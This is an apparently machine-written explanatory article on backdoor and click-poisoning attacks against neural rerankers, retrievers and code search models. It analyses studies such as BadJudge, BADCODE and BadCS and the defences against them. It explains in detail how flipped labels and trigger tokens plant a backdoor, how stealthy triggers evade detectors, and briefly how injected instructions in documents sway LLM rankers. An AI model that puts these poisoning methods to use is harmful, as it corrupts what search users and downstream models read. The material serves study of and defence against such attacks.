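# Backdoors and click poisoning in neural rankers and rerankers

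## How search results are ranked, and where the ranking can be tampered with

Search engines, shops and chatbots that look up information depend on rankers, which are models or algorithms that order items for a query. Most readers look only at the top of the list, so whoever controls the order largely controls what people read. Backdoors and click poisoning are two ways of corrupting the ranker itself. In a backdoor attack, an attacker trains the ranker to behave normally unless a hidden trigger, such as an odd word, is present. In click poisoning, an attacker feeds fabricated clicks to a ranker that learns from user behaviour. Both attacks matter more now that language models answer questions using retrieved texts, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), because the ranking also determines which texts the model is given.

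### From a million passages to five

Suppose a pet owner asks a chatbot how long fleas live, and the chatbot can search a million passages from veterinary articles, shop pages and forum posts. A first model, the retriever, picks the 100 most promising passages. These form the candidate set, whose size is k (here 100). A second model, the reranker, scores these passages again more thoroughly and keeps the best 5. These form the context set, whose size is m (here 5). The language model receives only the question and these 5 passages, then writes its answer.

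These sizes are realistic. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) searched 21 million Wikipedia passages and usually set k between 20 and 100. *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), which matches claims on social media to scientific papers, tried candidate sets of 20 to 100, settled on 50 and returned 5. The number kept after reranking varies more. *RAISE* (2026), a search for good RAG designs, tries values from 1 to 50.

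A simple rule follows, and it governs most of what an attacker can achieve. A passage reaches the language model only if

retriever rank ≤ k and reranker rank ≤ m

where the first rank counts against the whole collection and the second only against the other candidates. Neither stage can make up for a failure at the other. *Learning-to-Rank with BERT in TF-Ranking* (2020) notes that the share of relevant passages in the first list puts a ceiling on what reranking can do. For real Google queries, the 100 passages that Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever returned contained an answer 85.4% of the time. For the remaining questions, roughly one in seven, even a perfect reranker would have had nothing to find.

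An attacker who controls only the reranker can move only the documents that the retriever passes to it. If the retriever passes on the top 100, the attacker can lift a flea-powder advertisement from 100th place to first, but not from 101st. An attacker who controls only the retriever can force the advertisement into the candidate set, but an untampered reranker may well drop it to 60th. In systems without a reranker, the retriever alone determines the ranking.

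### Why there are two models

The usual modern retriever is a dual encoder. It turns the query into a list of numbers, a vector, turns each passage into another, and takes the dot product of the two as the score:

score(q, p) = u(q) · v(p)

If the question's vector u(q) were (2, 1), a passage with vector (3, 0) would score 2×3 + 1×0 = 6, and a passage with vector (1, 1) would score 3. Real vectors are longer; those used by Karpukhin and colleagues have 768 numbers. A passage's vector v(p) does not depend on the question, so the operator can compute all million passage vectors in advance. Each new question then takes one run of the model plus a fast search for the highest-scoring passages.

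A cross-encoder gives up this shortcut. Query and passage go into the model as one text with a separator between them, and one number comes out:

score(q, p) = f(q, p)

In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (2019), Nogueira and Cho built such a reranker from BERT, a language model pretrained on general text, and used its output as the probability that the passage is relevant. The model can relate every word of the question to every word of the passage, which may help it distinguish the lifespan of flea eggs from that of adult fleas. Some newer rerankers are large language models that receive the question and passage in a prompt. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search models, also counts these as rerankers and derives the score from how strongly the model favours "yes" or "no" as its next word.

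Joint reading is generally more accurate. The survey *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) concludes that dual encoders are less effective than comparable cross-encoders on sentence-similarity tasks, but far more efficient. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) estimates that a cross-encoder would take over 50 hours to find the closest match to one new question among 40 million on Quora. With precomputed, indexed vectors, the search takes a few milliseconds.

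Even on recent hardware, cross-encoders are too slow to score a million passages for every question, so they rerank only a short list of candidates. In *The Fusion Tax*, Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) measured a cross-encoder at 19 query-passage pairs a second on a 2026 consumer workstation. At that speed, scoring the 100 flea candidates takes about 5 seconds and scoring the full million takes over 14 hours, and each new question requires new scores. A small dual encoder on the same machine processed about 40 abstracts a second, so it would need about 7 hours for the million, but only once. *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) reports much faster reranking, at 17 to 66 milliseconds for 50 candidates, but at that rate a million passages would still take between 6 and 22 minutes per question.

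### Labels and clicks

Rankers learn their scores from examples, which come from two main sources. The first is pairs of queries and passages, each labelled by whether the passage answers the query. The best-known public set is MS MARCO, which has about a million real Bing queries and 8.8 million passages. Human annotators marked an average of one relevant passage per query.

In Nogueira and Cho's training procedure, the model gives each query-passage pair a score s between 0 and 1. The penalty is −log(s) if the pair is labelled relevant and −log(1 − s) if it is labelled irrelevant. A passage labelled relevant therefore adds a penalty of about 0.1 if it scores 0.9, and about 2.3 if it scores 0.1. Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to reduce the total penalty. The formula treats correct and false labels the same way, so if passages containing a certain odd word are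 always labelled relevant, the easiest way to reduce the total is to give passages with that word higher scores.

These models don't need many training examples. Nogueira and Cho used less than 2% of the available training data, and Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever beat BM25, the standard keyword-matching formula, after training on only 1,000 question-passage pairs. This probably helps an attacker who can slip only a few examples into the training data.

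The second source is the click log. *Query Chains* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2005) pointed out that few users will stop to judge results, whereas logs supply almost unlimited data at very low cost. *CLAX* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) fitted click models to a log from the Chinese search engine Baidu that holds over a billion user sessions. Companies have trained neural rankers on such data, and one model compared in *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* (2019) was trained on Bing clicks.

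Clicks carry information about relevance. When someone in Radlinski and Joachims' experiments clicked a result after skipping one above it, independent judges with a preference between the two agreed with the click 78% of the time, compared with 86% agreement between two judges. But position distorts clicks. In an eye-tracking study with 36 students, participants looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more. They also tended to scan from the top down, so a good result in eighth place often went unclicked because nobody had looked at it.

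### Two models of clicking

A system that learns from clicks needs a click model, an account of how people scan a list. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) names the position-based model and the cascade model as two of the most influential, and according to Hager and colleagues, most others extend one of them.

The position-based model multiplies two probabilities:

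P(click on d at position i) = eᵢ × a(d)

Here eᵢ is the examination probability, the chance that a user looks at position i, and a(d) is the attractiveness of item d, the chance that a user who looks at it clicks. Suppose users look at the first position 90% of the time and at the fifth 30% of the time. A mediocre flea page with attractiveness 0.4 in first place gets clicks from 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of users. A much better page with attractiveness 0.8 in fifth place gets clicks from 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%. A ranker that only counted clicks would keep the worse page on top, where it would continue to get more clicks. Position can therefore outweigh relevance, as *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) also observes. A common remedy is to weight each click by the inverse of the examination probability.

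The cascade model assumes instead that the user starts at the top, clicks the first attractive item and stops:

P(click at position i) = aᵢ × (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aᵢ₋₁)

where aᵢ is now the attractiveness of whatever item stands at position i. With three items of attractiveness 0.4, the click rates are 0.4, then 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. Identical items get very different numbers of clicks, and each list gets one click at most. The position-based model allows several.

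The click model a ranker is built on affects how much an attacker can do with one fake click. Under the cascade model, a click in fourth place means that the user saw the first three items and rejected them, so one fake click promotes one item and counts against three others. The same click is weaker evidence against those three under the position-based model, since the user may never have looked at them.

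### Four places to tamper

An outsider can tamper with the ranking at four points: the training labels, the model weights that operators download, the clicks, and the text of the documents.

The damage done by false training examples depends on how much control the attacker has over the data. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models that grade other models' answers, a task closely related to ranking. The tests poisoned 10% of the training data and used a rare word as the trigger. Someone who posts web pages in the hope that a developer will collect them controls the text, but not the labels or which pages enter the training set. The grader gave this attacker's answers the top mark in 1.25% of trials. The rate rose to 25% for a dishonest annotator, who controls both text and labels, and to 93.8% for someone who trains the model and so controls everything.

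Full control is plausible because some operators use models that others trained. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026), for example, describes a search system for physics papers that uses a ready-made public reranker trained on MS MARCO. This is a sensible choice, and nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with that model. But an operator who downloads a finished model usually has to trust whoever trained it. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), a study of poisoned retrievers, describes the retriever supply chain as already exploitable in practice, and operators get rerankers in much the same way.

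An attacker can submit false clicks without access to training files or weights. These clicks change the ranker only if it learns from clicks, and the effect is most direct in online learning to rank, where the system updates itself from clicks on the lists it is currently showing. A false click there can change the next list, and therefore which items honest users get the chance to click. *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) describes attacks that do not require the attacker to see how other users respond.

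Tampering with document text is different because it leaves the ranker unchanged. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the flea question. The reranker monoT5 reads the query and document in a fixed template and scores the document by how likely "true" is as the next word. It gave a relevance probability of 0.11 to a useless passage that said only that fleas live a long time and advertised remedies. Putting the word "true" twice at the front raised that to 0.46. The trick exploits a weakness left by untampered training, but it is not reliable. Across many queries and model sizes, adding such words sometimes lowered a document's ranking.

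The term "data poisoning" is used for two different attacks. In machine learning it more often means tampering with training data, which changes the model. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean planting malicious texts in a searchable collection, although no model is trained on those texts. "Planted passage" is a clearer name for a text that an attacker has only added to the collection.

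Poisoned labels and poisoned weights corrupt the ranker itself, false clicks do so only if the ranker learns from them, and document text never does. Deleting a planted passage removes its influence on an uncorrupted ranker, but it achieves little if the ranker has a backdoor, because the next text with the trigger will get the same treatment. Many backdoor attacks use two of the four points, first corrupting the ranker through labels or weights and later placing the trigger in a document.

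### Measuring an attack

Suppose a reranker orders passages about fleas sensibly but puts any passage containing the nonsense word "zq" first. That behaviour is the backdoor, and "zq" is the trigger. If an attacker planted it by altering 500 of 50,000 training examples, the poisoning rate is 1%.

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker gets the chosen outcome, but studies define that outcome very differently. Parry and colleagues count any rise in rank. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) counts only cases where an edited irrelevant passage ranks first. Suppose that over 100 queries a doctored passage climbs from 80th to 30th place in 60 cases, jumps to first in 4, and does not move in the other 36. The success rate is 64% by the first definition and 4% by the second. With m = 5, the language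 model would read the passage in only those 4 cases.

The success rate before the attack matters too. Tong and colleagues also poisoned a model that screens prompts for unsafe content, and report a success rate of 83%. The clean model already scored 45% on the same measure, so the poisoning added 38 percentage points.

Hit@k is the share of queries for which a given document ranks in the top k. If the attacker's passage ranks 1st, 1st, 3rd, 7th and 40th over five queries, Hit@1 is 40%, Hit@5 is 60% and Hit@10 is 80%. In the flea system, Hit@5 after reranking is also the share of questions for which the language model receives the passage.

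MRR@10, the official measure for MS MARCO, depends on where the relevant passages rank, not where the attacker's passage ranks. Each query scores 1 divided by the rank of its first relevant result, or 0 if that rank is beyond 10, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores. For example, three queries with first relevant results at ranks 1, 4 and 20 give (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.42. On the MS MARCO development queries, Nogueira and Cho's reranker raised MRR@10 from 0.167 for BM25 to 0.365. An attacker wants MRR@10 to stay the same on ordinary queries, since a drop might prompt the operator to investigate.

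The meaning of a figure also depends on which stage it describes. *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval* (2026) evaluates the two stages separately, using the share of relevant documents in the first 50 or 100 to judge the candidate set and the share in the first 5 to judge the final order. Rerankers are often tested on the assumption that the first stage has succeeded. *HAKARI-Bench*, for example, ensures that every candidate set contains a relevant document. An attack study makes a similar assumption when it places the poisoned passage among the candidates by hand. If a backdoored reranker puts that passage in the top 5 in 95% of such tests, but a real retriever would pass it on for only 20% of questions, the language model reads it for about 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% of questions.

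## A passage reranker trained to favour a marked passage

Only one published study appears to have put a backdoor into a passage reranker. Tong and colleagues included it as a case study in a March 2025 paper that is mainly about language models that grade other models' answers. They trained BERT-base on 200,000 MS MARCO passages and put the token "cf" into 20,000 (10%) of them. The poisoned reranker ranked the attacker's passage first for 96.9% of 6,980 test queries. The case study is only one paragraph and a small table, so readers have to infer much of the set-up.

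### How flipped labels teach the wrong lesson

*Comparative Analysis of Lion and AdamW Optimizers for Cross-Encoder Reranking* (Kumar, Pande and Damle, 2025) describes a common way to prepare MS MARCO for a cross-encoder. Each training item starts as a query with one relevant and one irrelevant passage. The developer splits it into two query-passage pairs and labels the relevant pair 1 and the irrelevant pair 0.

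An attacker can take an irrelevant pair, such as the question about how long fleas live and a passage about tax refunds. The attacker adds "cf" to the front of the passage and changes the pair's label from 0 to 1, which marks the passage as answering the question even though it still doesn't.

The model first computes a raw number z and then squeezes it into a score s between 0 and 1, using s = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). With the standard penalty for wrong scores, each training pair pushes z by an amount proportional to

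label − s

If the model gives the tax passage a score of 0.05, its false label pushes z upwards with a strength of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. The label of a truly relevant passage that already scores 0.95 pushes with a strength of only 0.05. Flipped labels therefore have an outsized influence, because they are so far from the model's scores.

Training on the falsely labelled pairs could increase how much words like "tax" and "refund" raise a passage's score, but those words also appear in many honest pairs labelled 0, which counteract the increase. The token "cf" appears almost only in pairs labelled 1, so little counteracts its effect on the score. The model therefore learns to rely on "cf", the one feature that explains the false labels.

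A simplified model shows the result. Let

z = c + w × t

where c is the evidence from the passage's content, t is 1 if "cf" is present and 0 if it isn't, and w is the weight that the model has learned for "cf". Say that an irrelevant passage has c = −3, which gives a score of 0.05, and a relevant one has c = 3, which gives 0.95. If training raises w to 7, the tax passage with "cf" gets z = −3 + 7 = 4 and a score of 0.98. It now beats the relevant passage. Without "cf", t is 0 and both passages keep their old scores, which is why ordinary tests may reveal nothing. BERT doesn't simply add up evidence like this, but the incentive during training is the same.

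*Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) notes that an attacker can poison a classifier's training data without knowing the model's architecture, training procedure or weights. This applies to a cross-encoder trained on labels of 1 and 0, because it is a classifier.

Tong and colleagues don't say how they chose or relabelled the 20,000 passages in the reranker test. Their general procedure gives every poisoned example the best possible label, so they presumably did the same here.

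### What the results table measures

The paper reports these figures for the reranker:

| Row | MRR@10 | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.226 | 0.687% | 3.13% | 6.81% |
| Poison | 0.205 | 96.9% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The Hit columns appear to show how often the attacker's passage ranked at or near the top. It came first for about 6,760 queries in the "Poison" row and about 48 in the "Clean" row. For a system that gives the language model five passages, the relevant figure is the Hit@5 of 98.0%, provided that the retriever has passed the attacker's passage to the reranker.

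The MRR column probably measures how highly the relevant passages rank, as MRR@10 usually does for MS MARCO. The table's value of 0.205 cannot be for the marked passage, because a passage that ranks first for 96.9% of queries has a mean reciprocal rank of at least 0.969.

The meaning of "Clean" is less clear. It could refer to an unpoisoned reranker, or to the poisoned reranker working on passages without the trigger. The MRR figures suggest the unpoisoned reranker, so the MRR column most likely compares two models on lists without the trigger. If the two rows came from one model, with and without a marked passage in the list, the marked passage would have pushed the relevant passages down one place in 97% of the lists. A relevant passage that falls from first to second contributes 0.5 to the average instead of 1. Starting from an average of 0.226, these shifts would lower MRR by at least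 0.03, whatever the original ranks of the relevant passages, but the reported drop is only 0.021.

On that reading, poisoning reduced ordinary ranking quality by about 9%. There were nearly 7,000 queries, so the drop is probably not due to the choice of queries, though another training run might give a different figure.

The paper also leaves out how many candidates the reranker had to sort and where they came from. In the "Clean" row, the Hit rate rises almost in proportion to the number of places counted, from 0.687% for one place to 6.81% for ten. A passage placed at random in a list of about 150 would have nearly the same rates, since 1/150 is 0.67% and 10/150 is 6.7%. So the attacker probably marked arbitrary candidates that had no particular reason to rank high, and the trigger caused nearly all of their rise. This makes the 96.9% more impressive than it would be for passages that were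 already near the top.

### A weak reranker to begin with

The clean MRR@10 of 0.226 is low for BERT. On the MS MARCO development queries, Nogueira and Cho got 0.347 with a BERT model of the same size. They reported 0.218 for KNRM, a neural ranker that predates BERT, and 0.167 for BM25 keyword matching. The clean reranker in the backdoor test therefore performed about as well as KNRM, and improved on BM25 by about a third as much as their BERT model did.

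Others have found values similar to Nogueira and Cho's. *Composable NLP Workflows for BERT-based Ranking and QA System* (2025) reports 0.34 after BERT reranking, up from 0.16. In *Scaling Laws for Cross-Encoder Reranking*, Seetharaman, Zamani and colleagues (2026) trained newer cross-encoders on 100,000 queries and used them to rerank BM25's top 100. Their best model, with a billion parameters, reached 0.329 on mean average precision, a measure close to MRR when each query has only one relevant passage. The version trained on 1-or-0 labels scored 4 to 5 points lower, still well above 0.226.

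MRR depends on the candidates, so comparisons like these need some care. Kumar and colleagues report values near 0.6 on a different split of MS MARCO. When one candidate is relevant, a random order gives an average of 0.29 with 10 candidates and about 0.02 with 150. The unknown candidate list in the backdoor test could therefore explain part of the gap, but BERT would normally score above 0.226 when reranking about 150 BM25 results.

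A shortage of training data doesn't seem to explain it either, since Nogueira and Cho's larger BERT reached about 0.29 after only 100,000 pairs. The difference may come from the choice of irrelevant passages, the length of training or the model's settings, none of which the paper describes for this test.

A reranker as weak as this baseline scores good passages only slightly above others, so a trigger doesn't have to add much to beat them. In the simplified model above, a relevant passage with c = 1 is easier to beat than one with c = 5. A well-trained reranker might therefore resist a little better. The arithmetic suggests that the difference would be modest, since longer training also gives the model more time to learn the trigger, but this guess is too uncertain to rely on.

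The reranker's weakness also makes it unclear whether anyone would notice the attack. An operator who compared this reranker with published results would expect an MRR of about 0.35 and would probably reject both the clean and the poisoned version. To show that a backdoor can go unnoticed in a useful reranker, an experiment would have to start with a good one and report how much the poisoning lowers its MRR.

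### How much access the attacker needs

The evidence on access comes from judges, which are language models that grade answers, rather than from the reranker. Tong and colleagues trained a judge from Mistral 7B, a small open language model, on 100,000 answers scored from 1 to 5. They also trained a second model, standing in for the attacker's product, to start every answer with the trigger. They measured attack success as the share of the second model's answers to 80 test prompts that received a score of 5.

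They imitated each kind of attacker in a different way:

- **Web poisoning:** They put the trigger only into answers that already had full marks, and changed no labels. Tong and colleagues point out that a real attacker can buy expired web domains that a public dataset still links to.
- **Malicious annotator:** They poisoned a random selection, since an annotator can't choose which part of the dataset to poison, and gave all of it full marks.
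- **Poisoned weights:** With full control of the data, they chose only answers with lower marks and raised them all to 5.

Besides "cf", they tested a rewrite in the style of the Bible and a rewrite with an unusual sentence structure, both of which are harder to spot. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded this often:

| Trigger | Web poisoning | Malicious annotator | Poisoned weights |
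|---|---|---|---|
| "cf" | 1.25% | 25.0% | 93.8% |
| Biblical style | 0% | 85.0% | 62.5% |
| Sentence structure | 0% | 10.0% | 87.5% |

Web poisoning fails because the content of an answer that already deserves full marks explains its label, so training does little to tie the label to the trigger. Flipped labels succeed because the content no longer explains the label. A web attacker may do even worse against a reranker. MS MARCO's annotators chose from about ten Bing results per query and marked one as relevant on average, so most passages with a planted trigger would be labelled 0, and the model would learn to associate "cf" with irrelevance.

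For "cf" and sentence structure, the success rate rises with the attacker's access, but the biblical style worked better for the annotator than for the attacker with full control. The number of flipped labels can't explain the jump for "cf". About a fifth of the annotator's random selection would already have had full marks, so the annotator would have flipped about 8,000 labels, but the success rate was only 25%. In a separate test with full control, 1,000 flipped labels produced a rate of 76.3%. Variation between training runs may be part of the explanation.

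That separate test varied the poisoning rate, using "cf" and full control:

| Poisoning rate | Attack success | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.3% | 22.5% |
| 2% | 67.5% | 23.75% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 95.0% | 45.0% |
| 20% | 97.5% | 27.5% |

For the lowest poisoning rate, 1%, the paper's text gives 81.2%, but its detailed table gives 76.3%. Either way, 1% was enough to control most of the marks. The attack was less stealthy than the headline suggests, because the judge with 1% poisoning agreed with GPT-4o-mini only half as often as the unpoisoned judge, which agreed 45% of the time.

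A judge that picks the better of two answers was even easier to corrupt with the trigger "cf", which succeeded 98.8% of the time with 1% poisoning. But the subtler triggers failed on this kind of judge. Even with full control and 10% poisoning, answers in the biblical style won only 10% of comparisons, and answers with the trigger sentence structure won 6.25%, both below the rate before poisoning.

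For the reranker, 1% would mean 2,000 marked passages out of 200,000. The judge results make it plausible that this would work, especially as a BERT reranker also scores one text at a time. But nobody has published a measurement of this, and nobody seems to have tried a subtle trigger on a reranker.

The version of BERT in the test converts all text to lower case, so it can't distinguish "cf" from "CF", the usual abbreviation for cystic fibrosis. In a medical collection, legitimate passages might therefore set off the backdoor and reveal it. A real attacker would probably choose a rarer string as a trigger, or a phrase that only the attacker's own pages contain.

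### Averaging two models as a defence

The defence that worked best on the judges was model merging. The defender takes two models that started from the same base model and averages their weights one by one:

merged weight = 0.5 × weight in A + 0.5 × weight in B

Tong and colleagues merged two judges that both contained the "cf" backdoor, one that scores answers and one that compares two answers. On the scoring task, attack success fell from 93.8% to 0%, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45.0% to 53.8%.

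Tong and colleagues explain on their conference poster that averaging two poisoned models removes the poison because training is partly random, so the models store the backdoor in different weights and averaging dilutes both copies. As a rough illustration, suppose the backdoor runs through two layers, so that its strength is the product of two weights. Averaging with a model that has nothing in those places halves both weights and leaves a quarter of the strength. The two models' copies together would therefore have half the original strength. In the earlier example, "cf" would be worth 3.5 instead of 7, and the tax passage would score 0.62, well below the relevant passage's 0.95. But if both models kept the backdoor in the same weights, averaging would leave it at full strength.

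Merging worked much less well on the comparison task, where it reduced attack success from 95.0% to 58.8%, compared with 22.5% before any poisoning. For the web attacker, success rose after merging, from 31.2% to 46.2%. The fall to zero therefore applies to only one kind of judge, and merging is not a general cure.

Nobody appears to have tried averaging the weights of two models to defend against a backdoored reranker. The defender would need a second reranker built from the same base model, which is realistic for BERT. But two rerankers trained for the same task, perhaps on the same poisoned file, may store the backdoor in more similar places than two judges with different tasks. Rerankers like Nogueira and Cho's also have a small final layer that turns BERT's output into a score. If the two developers initialised that layer with different random values, averaging could damage ordinary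 ranking too.

Further training on clean data may suit rerankers better. On the marking judge, it reduced attack success from 93.8% to 6.25%, although agreement with GPT-4o-mini fell by 10 points. Tong and colleagues consider the need for clean data a serious drawback, but search operators can often get MS MARCO from its official source.

ONION, a detector that looks for words that make a text less predictable, flagged 93.75% of the answers with "cf" but also 82.5% of those without it. A search engine that removed every answer flagged at that setting would lose most of its collection.

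### Work since then

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a follow-up on passage rerankers, whether built on BERT or on large language models. The judge results may carry over to rerankers built on large language models, because judges and these rerankers are often the same kind of model. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* points out that a model used to grade search results can also serve as the reranker that produces them. But a large language model that sorts a whole list at once works differently from one that grades a single answer, and the subtle triggers failed on comparisons, so some backdoors may not transfer.

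Most research on attacks against large language model rerankers studies attacks that require no tampering with training. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), for example, studies candidate documents containing instructions that can lead the model to rank them above better ones. The most similar training attack is on a recommender, not a reranker. *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations* (2025) trains a recommender to recommend any item whose title contains a trigger.

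Most of the newer work on poisoned search models, including *Backdoor in the Loop*, concerns retrievers. In *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026), the attacker downloads a public retriever, alters it and republishes it on a site such as Hugging Face. *DisarmRAG* (2025) notes that safe file formats, which stop a downloaded model from running malicious code, do not protect against harmful behaviour stored in its weights. An operator who downloads a reranker would have to find such behaviour by testing, without knowing which word triggers it.

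## Code search and recommendation models with a planted trigger

A code search model takes a request in plain English, such as "read a file", and ranks functions from a large collection. Programmers copy from the top of the list, and some coding assistants pass the top results to a language model, so an attacker who lifts an insecure function for a common request may get it into other people's software. Unlike the "cf" backdoor, which lifts a marked passage for any query, attacks on code search usually also depend on a word in the query, so marked code rises only when someone searches for that word.

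*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presented BADCODE, an attack that later studies often use for comparison. In the paper's example, the search query is "return whether the given URI is valid". A clean model ranked a function from the OAuthLib library 13th. The function contains a faulty check that can let an attacker knock a website offline. After the attack linked the query word "URI" to the code fragment "sh", the model ranked the same function first when "sh" was added to a name in its code.

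### Choosing the word and the token

Code search models learn from functions paired with the comments programmers wrote about them, and each comment stands in for a query. Sun and colleagues used CodeSearchNet, a public collection of such pairs, mainly its 457,461 Python pairs.

The attacker first chooses a target word. BADCODE removes words like "the" from the comments and takes the 20 most frequent remaining words, including "return", "file" and "data". A frequent word appears in enough training examples for the attacker to poison, and ordinary users will type it in searches such as "open a zip file" without knowing that it sets off the attack.

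The trigger is a token, meaning a short fragment of a name in the code. To choose one for the target word "file", the attacker counts the tokens in all functions whose comments contain that word, leaving out Python's own keywords. The attacker then discards tokens that are also common for other target words. This removes "get" and "name" but leaves "rb" and "wb", which Python programs use when they open a file to read or write raw data. With four random tokens, marked code ranked 45% of the way down the list on average, compared with 49% for four widely shared tokens and 21% for four of BADCODE's tokens.

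The attacker marks a function by adding the token to the function's name or to the name of its least-used variable. For example, "expired" becomes "expired_ite". The renaming doesn't change what the program does.

Unlike the "cf" attack, this one probably needs no false labels, since every comment keeps its own function. True labels barely helped the web attacker in the tests on judges, but here the token carries useful information. If most functions about files contain "wb" and few others do, then "wb" helps the model find the right function whenever the query contains "file". The insecure code doesn't have to appear in the training data, because the attacker can publish it later with "wb" in one of its names.

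### A push up the list

Sun and colleagues attacked search versions of CodeBERT and CodeT5, two small models for code from 2020 and 2021. They chose functions from about halfway down the search results and, across three target words and both models, moved them from an average of 47.4% of the way down the list to 11.1%. Mean reciprocal rank on normal searches fell only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.923.

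In a list of 1,000 functions, that is a rise from about 474th place to 111th, which few users would notice. Only 1.6% of the marked functions reached the top five. The attack works better on code that already ranks well. When the marked function started in 11th place, it entered the top ten in 78.8% of cases and the top five in 40.1%.

The 11.1% also reflects some selection. For CodeBERT, the main results use the best of five tokens tried for each word, and the average over all fifteen tokens is 17.9%. The lower figure isn't unfair, since a determined attacker could also test several tokens, but it assumes the attacker has done so.

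The attack also needs a lot of marked data. These are the results for "file" on CodeBERT:

| Share of "file" functions marked | Poisoning rate | Average position of marked code |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 3.1% | 21.9% |
| 75% | 4.7% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 6.2% | 10.4% |

In the last row, the attacker marks every training function whose comment mentions "file", roughly 25,000 in all. Someone who only uploads code to GitHub would struggle to control that many.

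BADCODE's marks are hard to see. Six computer science students, in two groups of three that decided by majority, looked for 25 marked functions among 100. They found 32% to 40% of the functions marked by BADCODE, but 92% to 100% of those marked by an older attack that inserts several lines of pointless logging code.

Two automatic defences, activation clustering and spectral signatures, did no better than the students. Both look for poisoned examples that stand out in the model's internal representations. They caught at most 17% of BADCODE's poisoned examples, and in 15 of 16 tests they flagged clean code at a higher rate than poisoned code, which is slightly worse than picking examples at random.

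It is unclear whether the two attacked models, CodeBERT and CodeT5, resemble rerankers or retrievers. Sun and colleagues say code search generally places queries and code in one vector space, which suggests separate encoding. But they don't say whether their versions of the models read query and code separately or together, and a BERT-style model can do either.

### BadCS and mismatched pairs

BadCS, from Qi, Yang and colleagues (2023), targets retrievers. All four victim models are dual encoders. Two are small networks trained from scratch, and the other two are CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT.

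Qi and colleagues argue that ordinary poisoning fails because a comment and its function already have a lot in common. If both mention strings and numbers, the model can match them on those words and ignore the trigger. BadCS therefore pairs each selected comment with the function that fits it least, then adds a keyword to the comment and a trigger to the function. Only the keyword and trigger connect the two, so the pairs work much like the flipped labels in the reranker test.

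The other part of BadCS changes the training itself. The attacker first trains a clean model, then trains a backdoored copy to reproduce its scores. For queries with the keyword, the attacker replaces the score of any function containing the trigger with 1.5 times the clean model's highest score. If the clean model scores three functions 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and the third contains the trigger, the copy learns to score them 0.8, 0.5 and 1.2. The attacker must control the training run, so the realistic attacker is someone who publishes a finished model.

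Qi and colleagues added the trigger to the function ranked 500th and counted how often it reached the top five. With 10% of the data poisoned, ordinary poisoning moved the function into the top five for 0.02% to 9.2% of queries, while BadCS did so for 81% to 100%. Normal search quality rose slightly in most tests, probably because the backdoored copy also learned from the clean model's scores.

The mismatched pairs alone produced most of this effect. Without the special training, they still put the marked function in the top five for 93% to almost 100% of queries on the two small networks. People who publish code usually write the comments too, so an outsider could post mismatched pairs without access to anyone's training run. An attacker on the web therefore has more power here than with MS MARCO's annotated passages. But Qi and colleagues didn't test the pairs alone on CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT,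 which resisted the full attack somewhat better.

The main tests used very rare keywords, such as "pyx2obj", which hardly any user would type. But on the two small networks, "file", which appears in 6.1% of the Python queries, worked about as well.

### What later work on code retrieval has added

BADCODE's tokens are easy to miss in a single function, but their repetition across a dataset makes them detectable. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with BADCODE, describes a defence called KillBadCode. It trains a simple language model on about 2,000 clean functions to predict each token from the previous three. It then deletes each token in the suspect data in turn and checks whether the remaining code becomes more predictable. Adding up these changes over all functions exposes the trigger, because a harmless oddity in one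 function rarely recurs in thousands of others.

On code search, KillBadCode found every function that BADCODE had poisoned and wrongly flagged only 1.1% to 1.4% of the clean ones. ONION, which examines each text separately, flagged about 80% of the clean functions and missed more than half of the poisoned ones. A common token such as "get", which appears in 61% of the Python functions, is a poor trigger for an attacker trying to avoid detection, because it already occurs with every kind of query and is therefore hard for the model to associate with one word.

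The same paper reports a stronger effect for BADCODE than the 2023 test did. Poisoning 1% of the data moved marked code from 46.3% of the way down the list to 4.7%, whereas poisoning 1.6% in 2023 moved it only to 31.6%. The newer test used a smaller training set, but that may not fully explain the difference, so BADCODE's real strength remains uncertain.

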